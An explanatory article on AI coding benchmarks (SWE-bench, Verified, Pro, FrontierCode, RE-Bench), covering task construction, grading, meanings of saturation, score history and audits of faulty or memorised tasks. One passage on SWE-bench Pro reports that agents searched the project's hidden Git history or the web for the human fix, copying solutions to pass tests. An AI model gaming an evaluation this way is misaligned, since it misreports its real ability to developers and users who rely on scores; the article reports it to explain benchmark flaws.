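# Forecasting AI coding benchmarks: SWE-bench, RE-Bench and when they saturate

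## What do SWE-bench and RE-Bench measure, and what does saturation mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and outsiders use them to judge how fast the field is moving. SWE-bench, released by researchers at Princeton and Chicago in October 2023, is the best-known benchmark for software engineering. Its tasks are bug reports and feature requests from real open-source projects, and the AI system has to change the project's code to fix the bug or add the feature. RE-Bench, released in 2024, covers machine-learning engineering tasks that take a skilled person hours. Forecasters have tried to predict when AI systems would "saturate" such benchmarks, but they have used the word in at least three ways.

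### Agents, scaffolds and graders

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a software project, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The scaffold also supplies tools, prompts, memory and sometimes retries. A model that works in steps this way, with tools such as a shell (for typing commands) and a file editor, is called an agent.

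*SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a very simple scaffold. The model takes one action, such as searching the code for a function name. It then sees the output and a reminder of how much of its text budget remains, and takes the next action. It has a shell, a file editor and a tool for applying patches (text files that list the lines to remove and add). Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history, because an agent could look up the human solution there.

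The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold built on document retrieval and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The scaffold still matters with stronger models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks with a bare command line and 54.7% inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the small GPT-5.4 nano, switching from the command line to Codex added almost 15 points. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a leaderboard that mixes different kinds of systems, and a separate "bash only" comparison for judging the models themselves.

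An automatic grader is a program that decides, without human judgement, whether or how well an agent did a task. SWE-bench's grader runs software tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of a program and check the result against the expected one. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test that would have caught it, and SWE-bench relies on these tests.

### From a merged fix to a graded task

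To build its benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. It then split each one into the edits to the tests and the remaining edits, which are the human fix.

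Next they restored the code to its state just before the change, added the new tests, and ran them without the human fix and then with it. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. They also threw out tasks whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

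The system under test gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the old code, 438,000 lines on average, but not the new tests. When it submits a patch, the grader restores the old code, adds the new tests, applies the patch and runs all the tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix, check whether the issue is resolved. The pass-to-pass tests, which already passed before the fix, check that nothing else broke. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and about 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch must pass all of them to get any credit, so one that fixes the reported bug but breaks an old feature scores zero.

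One of the tasks comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read QDP files, a plain-text data format, but a user reported an error with a file containing the line "read serr 1 2". Astropy recognised that command only in capitals, although the QDP program itself ignores case and people often type such files by hand. The report included a two-line file that triggered the error. The human fix changed two lines of code. One change made Astropy ignore case when it sorts lines into types. The other made it accept "NO", the marker for a missing value, in lower case too, which the report did not mention. The task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests.

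Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. It received the issue and the relevant file and wrote its patch in one attempt, so it was not an agent in today's sense. It chose a sensible place to edit, the search pattern for the command, but changed the capitals to lowercase, so the pattern matched lowercase commands and no longer matched uppercase ones. The fail-to-pass test still failed, and so did existing tests that had passed before. The patch was scored "not resolved", and on the researchers' finer scale it counts as a regression, meaning that it fixed nothing and left the code worse than before. An agent with a shell could have run Astropy's existing tests, seen the failures and tried again, which partly explains why agents became the usual approach on this benchmark.

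Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged the limits of such grading. In another task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 wrote its own conversion function, while the human fix used an existing library option. Claude 2's solution passed every test, so the grader treated it the same as the human fix. The grader can also miss new bugs because it runs only the test files that the original developers changed.

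### Verified and Pro

The recipe's weakness is that no person checks the tasks, even though the developers who wrote the original tests meant to check their own fix, not to grade someone else's. In one task, the issue says that a setting has no effect, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a later discussion. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated how vague each issue was and how fair its tests were, and one serious objection was enough to discard the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In total, 68.3% were discarded, which OpenAI admits is probably too strict. OpenAI kept as many of the remaining long tasks as it could and chose others at random to reach 500. This set,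 SWE-bench Verified, came out in August 2024, and most SWE-bench scores from the following years refer to it.

The same developers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) calculate that 39% of the tasks were rated at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, and 8% at one to four hours, with only three tasks rated longer. Human fixes changed an average of five lines in the shortest group and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group. If the estimates are right, about nine in ten tasks would take less than an hour.

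These time estimates may be too low. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four were labelled "under 15 minutes" and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks is a tiny sample, and as Brand and Denain point out, nobody has said how well those engineers knew the projects, which matters a lot for a fix of this size. The estimates also assume that the engineer finds the solution. OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail on some of the tasks, but its screening did not measure how many.

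Verified is also narrow in other ways. Nearly half of its tasks come from Django, and 87% are bug fixes, according to an Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain. At Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder. They dropped every task with a fix of fewer than ten lines, and the human fixes for the remaining tasks average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The full set has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Published Pro scores usually refer to the 731 public tasks, which are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Another 276 tasks come from start-ups' private code, and the researchers are holding back the other 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

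Grading still uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, but the agent is told more in advance. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. This removes much of the unfairness found in the original set, but also some of the engineering, since working out what a vague request means is part of the job. Deng and colleagues say that they measure how well a model carries out a detailed specification. They also say the tasks may take a professional hours to days, but this is their own judgement and is weaker evidence than even the rough time estimates for Verified.

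### A contrasting test: RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, scores agents on a continuous scale, unlike the SWE-bench family, which grades each task as pass or fail. Agents get working machine-learning code and run experiments to improve it as much as they can. A program scores the result, normalized so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. An agent can score above 1 because the reference solution is not the best possible. Human experts had eight hours for the same problems, so RE-Bench includes a comparison with human performance, which SWE-bench lacks.

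### Three meanings of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of a saturated benchmark. Some people mean that the score has reached its ceiling, the highest possible value, which is below 100% on a test with faulty tasks. Others mean that AI systems have passed a human reference level, and some mean that the test no longer separates better systems from worse ones.

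An invented example shows how far apart these can fall. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 40 are so broken that no correct solution can pass, so the ceiling is 92%. Skilled programmers average 70%. These are the five best scores at the end of each year:

| | Five best scores (%) | Above human level? | At the ceiling? | First and fifth distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 74, 66, 58, 49, 41 | Yes | No | Yes |
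| Year 2 | 92, 85, 77, 74, 66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Year 3 | 92, 92, 91, 91, 90 | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who cares about human level would call the benchmark saturated in year 1, although it still ranks the systems well. In year 2 the leader can't score any higher, but the scores would still tell a buyer a lot about the other four. The test stops being useful for comparison only in year 3. These stages can also come in a different order. If all five systems had scored between 79% and 81% in year 2, the test would have stopped separating them while scores could still rise by 11 points.

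Akhtar and colleagues would call that last case stagnation. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the best observed. If the scores cluster lower down, a better kind of model may still separate them. Their definition doesn't refer to human performance, because systems can exceed it and still differ from one another. By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

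The last column of the table follows their test. The standard error of a score *s* (a share between 0 and 1) on *n* tasks is normally √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues put √*n* in place of *n*, and count a gap between the first and fifth system as real only if

*s*₁ − *s*₅ > 1.96 × √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²).

For the invented benchmark, the gap has to exceed 27 points in year 1, 23 in year 2 and 17 in year 3. The actual gaps are 33, 26 and 2 points.

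Those margins are very wide because the researchers used the square root of the number of tasks, which makes 500 tasks count as about 22. Benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, and the researchers didn't want the biggest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. With the ordinary formula, gaps of four to six points would be enough to count as clear differences. The verdicts in the table would not change, but others would. For example, scores of 90% and 80% on a 500-task benchmark are clearly different by the ordinary formula but tied by theirs. Even a purely statistical verdict therefore depends on a choice about how to estimate noise. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of tasks, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

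The three meanings of saturation also don't apply equally well to both benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has no measured human score to pass, but it does have a ceiling, which would be between 90% and 95% if Brand and Denain are right that 5% to 10% of its tasks are faulty. RE-Bench has human scores and no obvious ceiling. A forecast that uses "saturated" to mean a particular score, such as 90%, may come true without the benchmark being saturated in any of the three senses. Current labels for Verified are also hard to interpret. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, an entry in a Stanford laboratory's benchmark catalogue, lists its saturation status as "No" without giving a criterion, while Epoch AI now marks the same benchmark "Flawed".

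## How did SWE-bench scores rise, and why was the benchmark abandoned?

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that Claude 2, the best model they tested, resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures come from different task sets and scaffolds, and most of the scores in between come from companies testing their own models.

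| Date | Model | Score (%) | Task set and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96 | Original set of 2,294 tasks; one attempt, no agent |
| By August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16 | Original set; Agentless scaffold |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2 | Verified; Agentless scaffold |
| December 2024 | o3 | 71.7 | Verified; preview version of the model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9 | Verified, but only 477 of the 500 tasks |
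| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5 | Verified, all 500 tasks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | Verified |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | Verified |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | Verified; average of five runs |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | Verified; average of five runs |

The 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 was a new high at the time, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of the model's documentation. The 93.9% for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with a new model. Outsiders would find this score hard to check because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In its June card, Anthropic reports 95% for Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that hand some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models, such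 as Claude Opus 5, may have scored higher since.

One of the jumps in the table came from a change of test. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original tasks and 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold, so a line from 1.96% to 33.2% overstates how much models improved. To check whether Verified was simply easier, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long the fix should take. Scores rose within the groups as well, most clearly in the two easiest. This fits its explanation that the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones, although OpenAI ran each scaffold only once.

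Scores on Verified don't all cover the same tasks either. Epoch AI notes that some tasks failed to run on the developers' machines, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Anthropic's later releases used all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been 71.5%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out. But the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 is too small to show which model is better. Scaffolds shift scores by more than that. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

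The pace is easier to see in the number of failed tasks. GPT-4o failed 334 of 500. Four months later, o3 failed about 142. It took another eleven months for the number to fall to 96, with Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview then failed about 30, and Mythos 5 about 22.

During the slow stretch, the leading models were effectively tied. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. On 500 tasks, a gap of less than about five points can be noise. Akhtar and colleagues would call this tie stagnation. It wasn't obvious then that a better model could score much higher. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had thought it was clear that the highest possible score on Verified was well below 100%, and hadn't been sure that 93.9% could be reached.

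### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI had the same suspicion. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue didn't specify. The other seven had various faults.

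One task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue asks for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function named "get_annotation", and the test file imports that function by name. If a programmer solves the problem with a differently named function, the import crashes and the solution fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of task when they built SWE-bench, and three developers then approved this one for Verified.

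One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that check more than the task describes. The original change fixed three separately reported bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last, which is that the function misses the root zero. OpenAI often saw models fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

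OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests need a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes describe the parameter, so the model may have learned about it from general Django material rather than from the benchmark, as an experienced Django developer might. But this knowledge lets a model pass a test that someone working from the issue alone would probably fail.

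To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's number, its text, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to find a prompt that would get the other model to reveal details GPT-5 hadn't supplied. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much itself.

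All three models reproduced human-written fixes or issue text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the number of a Django task and recited parts of the issue, the corrected search pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to Astropy, including the file, the method and the exact comment above the lines. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of another Django issue and wrote out the check that the fix had added to the login code.

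This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recite, and a model that recites a fix after 15 turns of coaxing may not use it when working on the issue. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but its published evidence consists of examples, not a comparison of pass rates. Exposure is unsurprising because developers commonly train on public code and, as Brand and Denain point out, half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They also mention a contrary result from SWE-bench Multimodal, a sister benchmark with screenshots, where a model did better on issues from after its training data ended. But the sample was small, and those issues may have been easier.

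OpenAI, one of the two makers of SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. It asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro. But Anthropic has continued to publish Verified scores, including the two highest in the table.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Recent models pass many of the 82 faulty problems in Verified. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which in February 2026 looked like a good explanation for the tie at 81%. In April, Mythos Preview scored ten points above that limit. Mythos 5 scores 95.5%, which means it passes about 478 tasks on average. Even if it solves all 418 of the other problems, it must pass about 60 of the faulty ones, or 73%.

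The 84% ceiling was already too low at the time of the audit. If the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82 faulty ones, a model that passed those 31 and all 418 others would score 89.8%. The count of 82 is also incomplete, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. This hardly affects the ceiling, since o3 presumably solved those tasks consistently despite any faults.

Luck can't account for much of the excess. A model might happen to choose the function name that a narrow test expects, but if it had a one-in-ten chance of this on each of the 82 problems, it would gain only about eight tasks, or 1.6 points. Mythos 5 is about 12 points above the supposed ceiling and passes three-quarters of the faulty tasks. Its score is an average of five runs, so a single lucky run can't explain it.

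Many of the faults may block some correct solutions and let others through. OpenAI chose problems that o3 had not solved *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them in some runs. OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", which implies that some can be solved. Brand and Denain give an example of a mild fault from their own review. The issue describes a problem with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. They marked the task as invalid because they had decided to be strict, but a careful programmer who fixed the hours would probably check the minutes too. In the SymPy task, a model that reworked the whole function could pass the tests for all three reports.

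If this is the main explanation, better models should pass more of the faulty tasks, because they read more of the surrounding code, follow the project's naming conventions, and look for related bugs. Scores on other benchmarks rose at the same time. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 87.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, up from 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Multimodal, it scored 59%, up from 27.1%. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview improved on internal tests that appear in no training data, but outsiders can't check those.

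Better engineering is a less convincing explanation where the tests depend on a detail that nothing in the project suggests. Memorisation is the obvious candidate in those cases, and Anthropic tried to measure it. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised. The estimate went up if the patch copied code or comments word for word where other solutions were possible, and Claude was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the problem as possibly memorised. It then recalculated the scores without the marked problems at every possible probability cut-off.

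At Anthropic's reference cut-off, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on Verified is 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remain. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

That is good evidence about the lead but weaker evidence about the score. Anthropic reports that when it put the suspicious problems back in, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The drop suggests that these problems are harder than average. Mythos Preview may have been good enough to solve them, but as Anthropic acknowledges, it may also have memorised them. In one case it worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

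The method also looks only for copied code, so it can miss other kinds of memorization that help a model on the faulty tasks. A model that remembers only that Django has an "edit_only" parameter, and writes everything else itself, could pass the narrow test with little copied code to detect.

The published numbers don't show how much of the score comes from memory and how much from skill. On Verified, 8% to 15% is between 40 and 75 problems, and Mythos Preview must pass at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones to reach 93.9%. Memory could account for most of those passes if the problems that Anthropic flagged are mostly the faulty ones. If the two lists barely overlap, the memorization that the check can detect explains very few of them. Neither company's analysis reports the overlap. Memory and skill can also both contribute to solving one task, as when a model remembers part of what a strict test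 requires and infers the rest.

### Epoch's lower estimate of the errors

OpenAI's 82 problems are 16.4% of Verified. Brand and Denain had used a similar method on a smaller scale in June 2025 to reach their estimate of 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks, 17% of the set, that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be both unsolved and invalid. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved brought the total to 10%.

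OpenAI's audit found more suspicious tasks than Epoch's, and a larger share of them turned out to be faulty. Applying OpenAI's 59.4% to Epoch's 85 tasks would give about 50 faulty tasks, or 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the difference comes from OpenAI looking at 138 tasks instead of 85. OpenAI had more reviewers and checked all of its sample, so its count of faults deserves more weight. Its higher rate is still surprising, because Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, and none of five strong systems had solved any of their 40 tasks.

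The later scores are better evidence of the ceiling than either estimate. An average score of 95.5% means that at most 4.5% of the tasks, or 22, are impossible to pass by any means, including memorization. This is just below the bottom of Epoch's range. OpenAI may still be right that 82 tasks are faulty, but a model can pass some faulty tasks, so subtracting their share from 100% doesn't give the ceiling.

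Verified also still ranks models in a plausible order. In Anthropic's June comparison, Mythos 5 leads on Verified, followed by Fable 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same order as on SWE-bench Pro. The Verified scores range from 95.5% down to 80.6%, so the benchmark still separated models when OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI's complaint is that part of this separation may reflect how much of the benchmark each model has seen.

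### SWE-bench Pro repeats the pattern

OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026 because its larger fixes seemed hard for models and because OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases there. No model could recite a complete human fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

OpenAI says the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Deng and colleagues published the benchmark, and the 80.3% matches Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5. In between, developers reported 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. Part of the rise may come from scaffolds, since the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found a 25-point gap between GPT-5's scores on a bare command line and in OpenAI's Codex.

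Some of it may also be cheating. The Pro tasks come with the project's history, which the version-control program Git stores in a hidden folder. CAIS collected records of agents that searched this history for the later fix or looked for the corrected code online. It then blocked agents' access to the folder and to GitHub, and gave them a new history with a single entry. It warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the loophole and that stronger models may find new ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its rankings after it found some models copying solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This kind of copying differs from contamination because the answer is in the test environment rather than the training data. A filter for memorised code might still flag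 it, since a copied fix can look the same as a memorised one.

Anthropic found signs of memorisation in Pro too. In its April system card, it said that Pro has no public leakage of the solutions, but in the June card it said only that the leakage is "reduced". *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on the Substack newsletter Point Estimate, puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, compared with a month or two on many other good benchmarks. It gives memorisation as a possible reason.

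In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex then investigated each one. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helps to tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a competent programmer could fill from the code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. They formed an opinion from the issue, the tests and the human fix before seeing the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

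The faults are largely the same as in Verified. Some tests are too strict, and some instructions leave out something the tests require. In a few tasks, the instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. These faults remained even though people had rewritten the issues for Pro and added lists of requirements and function names to prevent them. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, a programmer reports a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers had used. The programmer reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

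OpenAI also looked for tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests don't block correct solutions, so 30% of tasks being broken does not limit scores to 70%. Excluding the tasks with lenient tests leaves 170 to 180 whose faults could block a correct solution. Mythos 5 fails about 144 tasks in total, so it must pass at least 26 to 36 of those 170 to 180, or 15% to 20%. The same calculation for Verified gave 73%. A modest amount of good guessing, memory or copying would therefore be enough to explain the top score on Pro. But Mythos 5 could be passing more of the possibly blocked tasks than this minimum, because it surely fails some sound tasks as well. The lenient tests also mean that some of its passes are for incomplete work.

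OpenAI abandoned both benchmarks while Anthropic was ahead on them. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record on Verified in February, and in Anthropic's June comparison Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 on Pro by 80.3% to 58.6%. This is a reason to read OpenAI's audits closely, but not to dismiss them. OpenAI published examples from Verified that anyone can check, its own models were among the contaminated ones, and the LessWrong audit of Pro has results that overlap with OpenAI's.

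### What developers use now

Verified, Pro, and the multilingual and screenshot versions are all still in use. Anthropic's best published scores in June 2026 were 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on the multilingual version and 54.9% on the screenshot version. The screenshot score was lower than the 59% Mythos Preview had scored two months earlier, though Mythos Preview's results had varied by five points from run to run. None of these sister benchmarks avoids the problems that OpenAI found. They also take their tasks from public projects, and Anthropic found signs of memorisation in the multilingual one.

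OpenAI traces these faults to the use of old code changes, whose issues, fixes and tests don't always match. It wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically to test models, and it wants those tasks kept private. Pro already has some private tasks, drawn from start-ups' private code, and others that Deng and colleagues are holding back, but its well-known scores are for the public tasks.

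FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, is the clearest attempt so far at a better issue-resolution benchmark. Its tasks still start from real changes to open-source projects, such as a bug fix in the networking library aiohttp, but maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and Cognition's researchers reviewed each one. The agent gets the project and a single issue, and works alone until it submits a patch. The patch must first meet essential requirements, mostly hidden tests, and then earns points on a weighted list of further criteria. Another AI model grades some of these criteria, such as whether the agent wrote the tests it should have or used an approach that the task rules out.

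This design should reduce the number of unfair tests, because a maintainer who writes a task knows which solutions would be acceptable and has other people's patches in mind. The extra criteria also make it harder to get full marks for an incomplete fix. The design is weaker against contamination, since the original changes are public, and grading by a model can introduce its own errors.

Scores are still low. On the benchmark's "Diamond" tasks, Anthropic lists 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. The three models rank in the same order on Pro, but GPT-5.5 gets only a fifth of Fable's score here, compared with almost three-quarters on Pro. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, an early-access customer describes that model as approaching Fable's level on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. It is too early to conclude that models fail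 the remaining tasks only because the tasks are hard. The best score on Pro was also in the twenties when it came out, and it took strong models and hundreds of reviews by engineers to find out how many of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark.

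## How have agents done on research-engineering tasks that take people hours?

RE-Bench compares agents and people on much longer tasks than the small repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, METR's human experts still outscored agents when both had eight hours or more. Agents have since passed the experts, though the size of the lead depends on how many attempts an agent gets and which score is used.

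### The seven tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper that reuses the benchmark, describe all seven tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the grader computes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time on 1,000 data points |
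| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU program that computes running totals of a function | Logarithm of the running time on 100 billion random inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word vectors are in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) on a set of web texts |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a model, using only much smaller training runs | Loss of a model with those settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
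| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text, without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) on a set of web texts |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Share of wins against two other versions of GPT-2, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Share solved out of 175 problems the agent hasn't seen |

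Developers train AI models on chips called GPUs, and a kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

The Scaling Law Experiment is the closest of the seven to everyday research at an AI company. Large training runs are expensive, so engineers train small models first and extrapolate. The target model in this task takes 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train, and the agent may experiment only with runs that use less than a fiftieth of that. The agent never sees its score, because the grader trains the target model only after the agent submits its prediction.

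METR grades these tasks on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail because none of them has a known best answer.

### From seconds to a score

If *x* is the result of a run, *x*₀ the result of the starting code and *x*₁ the result of the expert reference solution, then

normalized score = (*x* − *x*₀) / (*x*₁ − *x*₀).

Where the grader computes a logarithm, *x* is the logarithm and not the raw number.

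Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the documentation for one of the company's models, has the figures for a worked example. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the original script took 300 seconds. The reference solution cut this to 94 seconds and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. That gives

(ln 47 − ln 300) / (ln 94 − ln 300) = (3.85 − 5.70) / (4.54 − 5.70) = 1.60.

If the score used seconds instead of their logarithms, it would be only 1.23. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so each halving of the running time adds about 0.6 points, whether it saves 150 seconds or 47. A score of 2 would require a running time of about 29 seconds. Google DeepMind describes Gemini's result as double the human baseline score. The running time is half the human baseline's, at 47 seconds compared with 94, but the score is 1.60 on the logarithmic scale that Kwa and colleagues describe.

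The graders for Fix Embedding and Restricted Architecture MLM also subtract 1.5 from the loss before scoring it, presumably because text is never fully predictable and no model could get much below that. Lowering the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 therefore earns the same credit as lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each step halves the part that a better model could remove.

The RE-Bench score is the average over the tasks. A single task can contribute 1.6 or more, so an agent can have a high average despite weak results on other tasks.

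### What the experts managed

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Of these, 82% scored above zero, meaning they improved on the starting code, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

A score of 1 is therefore well above what a typical expert achieved in eight hours. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "human-normalised score" for its results, which can obscure this because the human is whoever wrote the reference solution.

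Kwa and colleagues point out that the experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The baseline is therefore an expert with the AI tools of 2024. The experts would probably have done somewhat worse without those tools and much better with a 2026 coding agent.

### How to spend 32 hours

Wijk and colleagues compared human experts and AI agents at three time budgets. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

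The 32-hour budget is a total across separate attempts, scored by best-of-*k*, which keeps the highest score from *k* attempts. For people, this means the best of four eight-hour attempts, so no expert worked for 32 hours on one task. An agent could also make four eight-hour attempts, or it could make 16 attempts of two hours each or 64 of half an hour.

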